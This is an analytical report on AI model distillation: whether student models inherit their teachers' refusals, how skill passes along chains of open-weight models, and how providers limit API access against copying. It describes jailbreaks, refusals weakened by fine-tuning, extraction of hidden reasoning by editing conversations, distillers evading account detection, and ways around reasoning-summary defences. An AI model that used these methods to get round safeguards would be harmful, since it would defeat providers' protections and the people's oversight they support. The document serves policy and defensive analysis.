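A model that can write exploits is more dangerous if it will write them for anyone who asks. Claude declines many such requests, and Anthropic's classifiers block others. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous skills could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The claim covers several protections, but a student model could copy only Claude's refusals.

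### What a student can copy

Refusal training shapes a model's answers, so a student trained on those answers could in principle copy its effects. The student doesn't acquire the provider's classifiers, though its training data may lack examples of whatever they blocked. A developer that publishes its weights also can't use account bans to stop people who run the model themselves.

A system outside a model's weights can prevent many of its unsafe answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time with the company's risk-control system running and more than 20% of the time without it. For V3, the figures were about 5% and 15%. People who download the weights get the models without that system.

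Anthropic is therefore clearly right about classifiers and account bans, but its point would also apply to an open-weight model trained without a teacher. It is still unclear whether a student model inherits its teacher's refusals.

### How refusals would pass from teacher to student

In the simplest case, a student model learns to refuse from refusals in its training data. Suppose a developer saves 10,000 of Claude's answers, 200 of which are refusals. The student gets 200 examples of refusing if the developer keeps them and none if the developer deletes them.

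Developers have good reason to delete the teacher's refusals, since a student learns nothing about coding from them. Often they don't need to search for refusals, because keeping only successful attempts removes them. If a model declines to repair a program, the failing test still fails. Most of the requests that Anthropic described were ordinary coding and reasoning tasks, which Claude would rarely refuse.

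The student may also have refusals from earlier training. Distillation can add to these, weaken them or leave them unchanged. To find out which, researchers have to compare the student with the same model before distillation.

### The safety of R1's students

DeepSeek made this comparison possible when it released R1 with six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the largest of these alongside Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was made from. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with OpenAI's closed o3-mini for comparison:

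| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama trained on R1's answers | R1 (the teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (5,694 prompts on broad safety rules) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| MITRE (377 requests for help with cyberattacks) | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code-running tool (500 requests) | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

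The student was less safe than the original Llama on all four tests. On AirBench and the code-running test it was also less safe than R1, so copying R1's behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning itself weakened Llama's existing refusals. Llama rarely refused to begin with on two of the three tests that concern hacking or fraud. The clearest sign of damage is the 27-point fall on the code-running test.

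Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students in Chinese for *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, with more mixed results. The average refusal rate on risky questions barely changed, from 60.7% before distillation to 59.4% after it, while harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The four models that had given harmful answers gave fewer after distillation, but the two that had given none began to give some (1.3% and 0.9%). The researchers suggest that R1's answers helped models that had seen little Chinese text. The test questions were mostly about topics such as discrimination and social values, so the result is weak evidence about hacking requests.

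The same team then fine-tuned the six students on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. The students' average refusal rate rose to 66.9%, higher than before distillation, and their reasoning ability barely declined. A developer that wants its distilled model to refuse harmful requests can therefore train it to do so.

### Copying refusals on purpose

If refusals pass through examples, a student trained on thousands of them should refuse more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They gave it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals, in ten languages. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on its responses and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The table shows how often the prompts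 produced an unsafe answer:

| Model | Before training (%) | After training on o1-mini's refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |

o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the prompts. The students moved away from their teacher, although Llama's change was small enough to be chance.

Part of the reason seems to be that o1-mini often does more than refuse. About a third of its responses were what the researchers call boundary cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject that avoid anything harmful. A small model may learn from these to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these cases, the damage shrank or reversed.

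Other attempts to copy safe behaviour have worked better. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a model distilled from R1 that became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from Qwen3-8B, though it got worse at reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a gap between teacher and student remained even when researchers tried to pass on safe reasoning, and that a more capable teacher did not always help. Even a developer that wanted Claude's refusals would probably copy them imperfectly.

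### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also damage a student's refusals. If none of the examples involves a harmful request, the loss doesn't penalize the student for becoming less likely to refuse one, while thousands of examples train it to help.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Both teachers and students had already learned to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the students went along with on two tests. The ranges cover two ways of formatting the training text:

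| Student | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 29.8–39.8 | 26.7 | 27.4–30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 14.3–19.6 | 16.0 | 19.2–51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 17.8–30.8 | 36.3 | 34.9–41.0 |

Nearly every figure got worse, but by very different amounts. Gemma complied with 19% or 51% of the SORRY-Bench requests depending only on formatting, so one experiment's result is a poor guide to how much another student's refusals would weaken.

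Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama 3 8B model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. When tested on 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 86%, Meditron to 66%, and the original Llama model to 46%. Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's safety did not transfer, but Meditron had little safety to transfer. The more important result is that the training made the student less safe than the original Llama model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar "systematic degradation of safety alignment" in models that had learned to reason by simple distillation.

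The students in these experiments were small, and most had learned to refuse before distillation. Large developers usually add safety training late, as DeepSeek did with R1. Distillation may have done little to weaken refusals in their finished models, because most of the refusal training came afterwards.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher's traits can also pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes comes to favour cats too. If refusals could pass to a student this way, one trained on harmless code written by Claude might pick up Claude's refusals even if a developer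 had deleted every refusal from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, and not when the two had independent starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why the starting model matters. Let Δ be the small change to the shared starting weights that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose training reduces half the squared difference between the outputs. One training step of size η changes the student's weights by

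step = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever text the student trains on, its weights move at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the trait has no effect on that text. If the two models start from different weights, JΔ no longer describes the difference between them, and the result doesn't hold.

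Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models, most of them with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student was more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
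|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is far weaker without one. Claude and the Chinese models allegedly distilled from it started from different weights, so Claude's refusals are unlikely to transfer strongly this way. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. But Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of one small model.

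Weak refusals do pass between copies of the same model. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals, collected its answers to harmless questions and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. They then measured

transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

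where each rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely. With Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, the ratio was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the damage. Llama 2 students took on 25–32%, and almost none until the teacher's refusals had largely collapsed.

A more general attitude to harm can pass between model families. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller models, two from other companies, on each teacher's correct answers and tested the students in scenarios where an operational goal conflicted with human safety. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 52% of these scenarios after learning from the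 cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 31%. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model.

The two teachers' students showed no consistent difference in refusing harmful requests. But the teachers themselves refused such requests about equally often, so this result doesn't rule out refusals passing between model families. None of these studies took a teacher with strong refusals and a student from another family with few, trained the student only on the teacher's harmless answers, and then measured the student's refusals. That experiment would be the closest to the case Anthropic describes.

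### What governments found in released models

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing institute, evaluated three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

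CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The 94% therefore reflects refusal training alone, which is what anyone who downloads the model gets. The comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 may be uneven because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those models' weights, so CAISI presumably reached them through their providers, perhaps with some system-level safeguards active.

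R1 refuses plain requests fairly often. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that it turned down 67.6% of risky questions in a Chinese-language test, about 8 percentage points more than V3. But prompts worded to get around its refusals can succeed. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of the 50 jailbreak prompts tried by researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania.

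None of these tests shows where R1's refusals came from. If DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suspected, R1 inherited little of those models' resistance to jailbreaks. Otherwise, the results are not evidence about inheritance.

Refusals also hardly hindered the hacking tests of July 2026. The UK's AISI met only a few from DeepSeek V4-Pro, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the separate UK–US test. V4-Pro's refusals may have been copied from an American model or come from DeepSeek's own training, and AISI does not say which.

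### How much inherited refusals would matter

Anthropic is probably right that distilled models don't retain Claude's refusals, but its February disclosure includes no safety test of a distilled model. The word "stripped" is also misleading, because Claude keeps its protections and the developer trains a different model that never had them. How readily the new model refuses depends mostly on its own developer's safety training. Unauthorised access makes little difference, since Budathoki and colleagues saw refusals weaken even when the teacher and student came from the same company.

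Inherited refusals would also do little to lengthen the cyber lag because, as AISI notes, anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Even a perfect copy of Claude's refusals would probably delay a capable attacker by much less than the months at stake. It would do more against people who lack the skill to retrain a model, or who use an unmodified open-weight model through a hosting company. These people can still try jailbreaks, and R1's results suggest that weak refusals wouldn't stop them. A business may also weaken an open-weight model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data.

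A teacher's refusals probably matter more for what they keep out of the student's training data than for any refusals the student inherits. A student that has never seen a finished exploit has to learn to write one some other way, and a user can't get that skill just by reversing the student's refusal training. Leaving skills out is a more robust protection than refusals if it works, but it is difficult. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model kept most of its exploit skill.

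## How skill spreads from one open-weight model to the next

Anyone can pass on an open-weight model's skill by downloading the model, giving it thousands of problems and fine-tuning a second model on its answers. They can then train a third model on the second model's answers. Such a chain is a distillation cascade.

A closed provider can interfere with distillation. Anthropic, for example, bans accounts, blocks the network addresses of some organisations and makes its models summarise their reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). None of these measures works on a downloaded model, which needs no account and writes out its reasoning in full. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which a closed provider's customers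 can't see. This is easiest when the two models divide text into the same tokens.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 together with six smaller models. It made these by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, mostly single questions with single answers. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models, though it expected that doing so would have improved them a good deal.

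The table shows the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, in per cent. MATH-500 has much easier mathematics problems than AIME, and GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student | 8 | 89.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
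| Qwen student | 14 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student | 70 | 94.5 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

As the students get smaller, their accuracy falls slowly on easy problems and quickly on hard ones. The smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of its score on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter student reaches 87% of R1's LiveCodeBench score with about a twentieth of its parameters. The 70-billion-parameter student does no better at coding than the 32-billion one, so something other than size probably limited it, such as the Llama model it started from.

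DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, outperformed the best closed models in mathematics, which DeepSeek calls remarkable, but not in coding. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME (28.9% against 9.3% and 16.0%) but scored about half as much as either on LiveCodeBench. The larger students are more impressive. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, lists OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1-mini at 53.8% on LiveCodeBench. The 14-billion-parameter student almost matched that score, and the 32-billion-parameter student beat it.

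The students are also much easier to run. R1's files take up over 650 gigabytes, while the 32-billion-parameter student would need roughly 32 gigabytes at R1's rate of about one byte per parameter. The programmer Willison wrote on the day of the release that his laptop could handle models of up to about 50 gigabytes, so he turned to the distilled ones. The difference is mostly in memory, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, close to the student's 32 billion.

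DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Its model card, as reproduced by the hosting company Novita AI, expressly allows "distillation for training other LLMs". The distilled models built on Llama are also subject to Meta's licences. Even if DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI suspects, someone who trains a model on R1's answers would have no customer agreement with OpenAI to break.

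### Public collections of traces

Within months, several groups had published R1's traces as training sets, so later developers didn't have to run R1 themselves. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) lists some of these sets, including OpenR1, which contains 418,000 traces for 191,000 mathematics questions, and Synthetic-1, which also covers real software engineering. Some sets reused questions from others. Light-R1, for example, took many of its questions from OpenR1 and OpenThoughts. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's student models from such sets.

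OpenThoughts is the best documented of these projects. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, describe four generations of data, each of which they used to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | none | 15.0 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 27.4 |
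| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 64.5 |

On these figures, the first set of R1's traces did not improve the model's mathematics and made its coding worse. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the set's makers had reported gains in both subjects, so the result may depend on how the tests were run. The later gains are too large to be explained by differences in testing. The last version also beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests, although both started from similar models and neither was trained with reinforcement learning.

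The improvement did not require a stronger teacher. For the final set, the researchers replaced R1 with Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B, which scored lower than R1 on the tests but produced better students. One possible reason is that QwQ's reasoning is closer to what a small Qwen model could write. The choice of questions mattered more. When R1 answered 31,600 questions from each source, the students' average coding score ranged from 7.0 to 27.5 depending on the source. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, which suggests that a student can still learn well when a fair number of its teacher's answers are wrong.

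Other developers then built on DeepSeek's students. AceReason and Skywork-OR1 applied reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter student, which raised its average on the same 12 tests from 42.9 to 52.9 and 51.6 respectively. Reinforcement learning alone would probably not have got a model of that size so far. DeepSeek says its early attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch this way failed because the model began to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. Passing skill from model to model is therefore most useful to developers of small models, because those models need a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning improves them much.

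### Kimi K2.5 and Inkling

In 2026 the same method helped to train a much larger model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 15 July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* says that the company began the later stages of training by fine-tuning the model on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning used a small fraction of the computing power, while most went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks.

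Moonshot had published K2.5's finished weights, so Thinking Machines needed no account with Moonshot. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2 Thinking, required the largest commercial users to display the Kimi name, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports. A developer can also train the downloaded weights directly, without using traces. The coding company Cursor built its own model on K2.5 this way, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

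In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, a Chinese company, but nobody has shown that any of them went into K2.5. If they did, an American company has legally acquired some of what Moonshot took from Claude without permission.

Thinking Machines gives these scores, in per cent, for K2.5, Inkling and a preview of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters:

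| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agentic coding) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 52.7 |
| Tau 3 Banking (agentic tasks) | 14.2 | 23.7 | 13.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 20.9 |

Inkling is level with K2.5 on the first two tests and well ahead of it on the others. The comparison is rough because Thinking Machines tested Inkling in its own coding setup and took many of the other models' scores from their developers. But imitating K2.5 is unlikely to explain a 12-point lead over it, so the lead probably comes from Inkling's own training or from its other teachers. K2.5's data may have saved Thinking Machines some time at the start. According to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*, the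 company plans to train its next model on entirely self-contained data after the general stage, which suggests that it regarded the borrowed data as a convenience.

### Which skills survive in a smaller model

Inkling-Small matches Inkling on science questions and software repair with less than a third of the parameters. It does much worse on two of the agentic tests and on factual questions, though the two models are level on MCP Atlas, which also tests tool use. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports the same weaknesses in agentic tasks and factual knowledge for the finished version. Thinking Machines does not say that it distilled Inkling-Small from Inkling, and it improved the smaller model's general training, so these results are better evidence about the effects of size than about distillation.

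The 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker models also didn't gain factual knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, the original Qwen model scored 12.7%, DeepSeek's student 12.4% and OpenThinker3 10.2%. The same training more than tripled the model's mathematics score. A small model seems able to learn how to work through a problem but has little room for facts. Hacking needs both, because an attacker has to know how particular programs, protocols and defences behave, although a model that can search the web or read documentation can make up for some of what it doesn't know.

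The 2025 trace collections provide little evidence about long agentic tasks. R1 could not use tools, so students could not learn tool use from its traces, and the 12 tests that Guha and colleagues ran cover only mathematics, contest programming and science questions. Later open-weight teachers filled part of this gap, since the SWE-Master agent learned software repair from two of them. But the SWE-smith student tended to get stuck in long sessions, and Inkling-Small's results on Terminal-Bench also suggest that shrinking a model reduces its performance more on long tasks than on short ones.

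It is also unclear how much is lost over several generations. If each student kept 87% of its teacher's score, as the 32-billion student did on LiveCodeBench, the third in a row would keep

0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.66

or about two-thirds of the first teacher's score. Real chains needn't lose this much. Each new developer can go back to the strongest open-weight teacher instead of the latest student, and it can add reinforcement learning at every step, as the AceReason and Skywork teams did.

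### What the cascade does to the cyber lag

The usual lag follows the best open-weight model of any size, whereas a cascade mainly affects smaller models. It therefore helps to calculate a lag for each size:

L(s) = D(s) − T

T is the closed model's date, as before, and D(s) is the date on which an open-weight model with at most s parameters reached the same level. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student, and both beat o1-mini's LiveCodeBench score of 53.8%. The lag was therefore four months both for R1, which is too big for almost any personal computer, and for the student, which fits on a good laptop. Without distillation a model of the student's size would have taken longer, since the one that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone fell well short of o1-mini.

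The cascade thus makes a given level of skill available in smaller, cheaper models. AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag would miss this, because they follow the strongest open-weight models. Smaller models matter for defence because few people can run the largest ones themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even in compressed form, which means four to eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Attackers can rent such machines or pay a hosting company, but a model that runs on their own computer is more private and costs little per attempt. So far, small models have mostly learned the easier hacking skills from open-weight teachers, as the CTF-Dojo results showed.

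Restrictions on closed models directly affect only distillation from those models. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped all unauthorised distillation, smaller models could still learn from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and continue catching up with them. Restrictions could slow this spread indirectly by making the next generation of open-weight teachers weaker. How much weaker depends on how heavily developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot rely on American models.

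The main argument against worrying about cascades is that the best open-weight model still limits what they can pass on. A student can't copy a browser exploit from a teacher that has never written one. Inkling overtook one of its teachers, but only after a huge training run of its own, and it still trailed the best Chinese open-weight models. Thinking Machines also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed and concluded that the model did not materially increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company was judging its own product, but its conclusion fits the benchmark scores.

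The objection holds for the most advanced attacks, which smaller models can't learn until a large open-weight model can carry them out. It is weaker for less advanced attacks. Most organisations are easier to attack than Chrome's V8 engine, and a moderately skilled model that thousands of people can run cheaply may do them more harm than a stronger one that few can afford.

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer limit what other models can learn from it. In November, Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would withhold the model's weights until outside testers finished their safety tests, which it expected to take about a week.

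## Whether limits on API access can slow the transfer

A provider that keeps its weights private decides who can send requests to its model, how many they can send, and how much of the model's output they receive. Developers who collect outputs mostly use the API (application programming interface), the service through which a program sends requests and receives answers. Each limit on the API affects a student model's training data differently. Regional blocks and account bans reduce the number of answers. Hiding the reasoning leaves only the answers, and altering the answers makes them less useful for training. Blocking hacking requests removes answers on that subject.

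### Blocking customers by country and identity

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In February 2026 it also tightened identity checks on education, security research programme and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American companies to verify customers more strictly, according to Help Net Security.

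These checks did not keep Chinese developers out. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, ran from May to July, after the stricter checks began. Resellers are a large part of the reason developers still got access. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Anthropic hasn't estimated how many requests the checks prevented, so it is unclear whether campaigns would have been much larger without them.

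These limits also burden honest customers. Programmers in China lose access to Claude even if they would never train a model, and students and small companies elsewhere face more paperwork. The stricter checks on security researchers are the most awkward, because those researchers are among the defenders the cyber lag is supposed to help.

### Finding accounts that work together

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with the reasoning written out. An analyst might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The three agencies list other signs, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

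Checking accounts one at a time misses much of this traffic. At its peak, Alibaba sent around 860 requests a day per account, far more than a person would type. But the fraudulent accounts that forwarded Moonshot's customer requests to Claude averaged only about six a day each, fewer than many ordinary customers send.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July, an average of about four each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the whole campaign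 by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together.

OpenAI stopped the campaign almost four weeks after it began and three days after its peak. It did not say how many of the requests succeeded. The peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so any data from requests at the peak could only have helped later models.

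Stricter detection also catches more honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest:

20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000 distillers flagged

9,980,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 honest customers flagged

More than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest customer in a thousand. A company that runs coding agents overnight could easily be flagged, since its accounts are also active around the clock.

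Providers can't recover data that a developer has already saved, so it matters how quickly they detect distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from public reports that providers mostly recognise groups of related requests in hindsight. They think recognising them in real time would be one of the most valuable defences, because it would also catch developers who use a closed model to grade their own model's attempts.

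### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to Amazon Web Services' documentation, *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic now says that customers never see the raw reasoning, and many of its models show no reasoning by default. Customers pay the same amount for the reasoning however much of it they see.

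Hiding the reasoning should weaken a student only to the extent that the student learns from the reasoning rather than the rest of the answer. In the R2E-Gym experiment, most of the student's gain came from Claude's actions alone.

Javaheri and colleagues tested distillation from summarised reasoning traces. Their teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and whose full traces were available. They summarised the traces and had a weak model write out fuller reasoning from the summaries and final answers. They then fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on this rebuilt reasoning and another on the original traces.

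Immediately after fine-tuning, the copy trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse than the other copy. After both were also trained with reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same, and both did better than a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers got similar results with summaries from two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They told the providers before publishing.

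The likely explanation is that the student needs only a rough idea of how to solve a problem, enough for a few early successes that practice can build on. Rebuilt reasoning is apparently good enough for that. Earlier tests of defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured the student only straight after distillation, so they may have made the defences look stronger than they are.

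These results come from small models and mathematics problems. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for long coding sessions but did not run that experiment. They also did not attack the providers' strongest models. A summary could lose more useful detail on a problem that takes a frontier model several hours than on a competition question.

Hiding a model's reasoning prevents honest customers from checking how it reached its answer. An engineer who receives a patch for a security flaw, for instance, may not see which other causes the model considered and ruled out. But hiding the reasoning also stops models from revealing passwords and other secrets that they repeat while working.

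### Anthropic's changes of autumn 2026

Claude's API does not rely on stored conversations, so it sends Claude's hidden reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software returns it with each new message so Claude can use it to continue its work. Anthropic found that people were editing the earlier conversation in ways that could make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix, in which the API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts.

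On four of its models, Anthropic also lets only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, have it read. Saved reasoning from a banned account is therefore much less useful to whoever holds it. Anthropic restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards as well. OpenAI made similar changes after the July campaign but still has to extend them to its models on partners' services.

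There is some evidence that closing a particular route works. In early July, security researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The researchers could not repeat the attacks after the providers acknowledged their report. Anthropic gives no figure for how much preserved thinking has reduced distillation.

How much these changes slow a student depends on how much more it learns from the full reasoning than from a summary. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the difference is small. However, Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot went to some trouble to extract the full reasoning when summaries were freely available. Perhaps the companies had found that large models learn things from the full text that experiments with small models can't show, or perhaps extracting it cost so little that they did it anyway.

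Some honest developers have to rewrite their software, because programs that shorten a long conversation, add reminders or change the available tools partway through can now trigger the error. Developers can drop the old reasoning instead, but Claude may then write many more tokens, which raises the cost. To reduce this burden, Anthropic has added its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools.

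### Altering the answers

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but change it so that a student model trained on it learns poorly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) describes the best-known method. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the method steers it towards the ones that would harm a student most.

The provider doesn't know which model the student will be, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible token v, the provider wants to know how much worse the stand-in would get at, say, mathematics after one training step on v. Measuring this directly would take a separate training step and a mathematics test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They copy the stand-in once and move the copy's weights a tiny distance, set by ε, in the direction that makes it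 worse at mathematics. The harm from token v is then approximately

Δ(v) = [log p₂(v) − log p₁(v)] / ε

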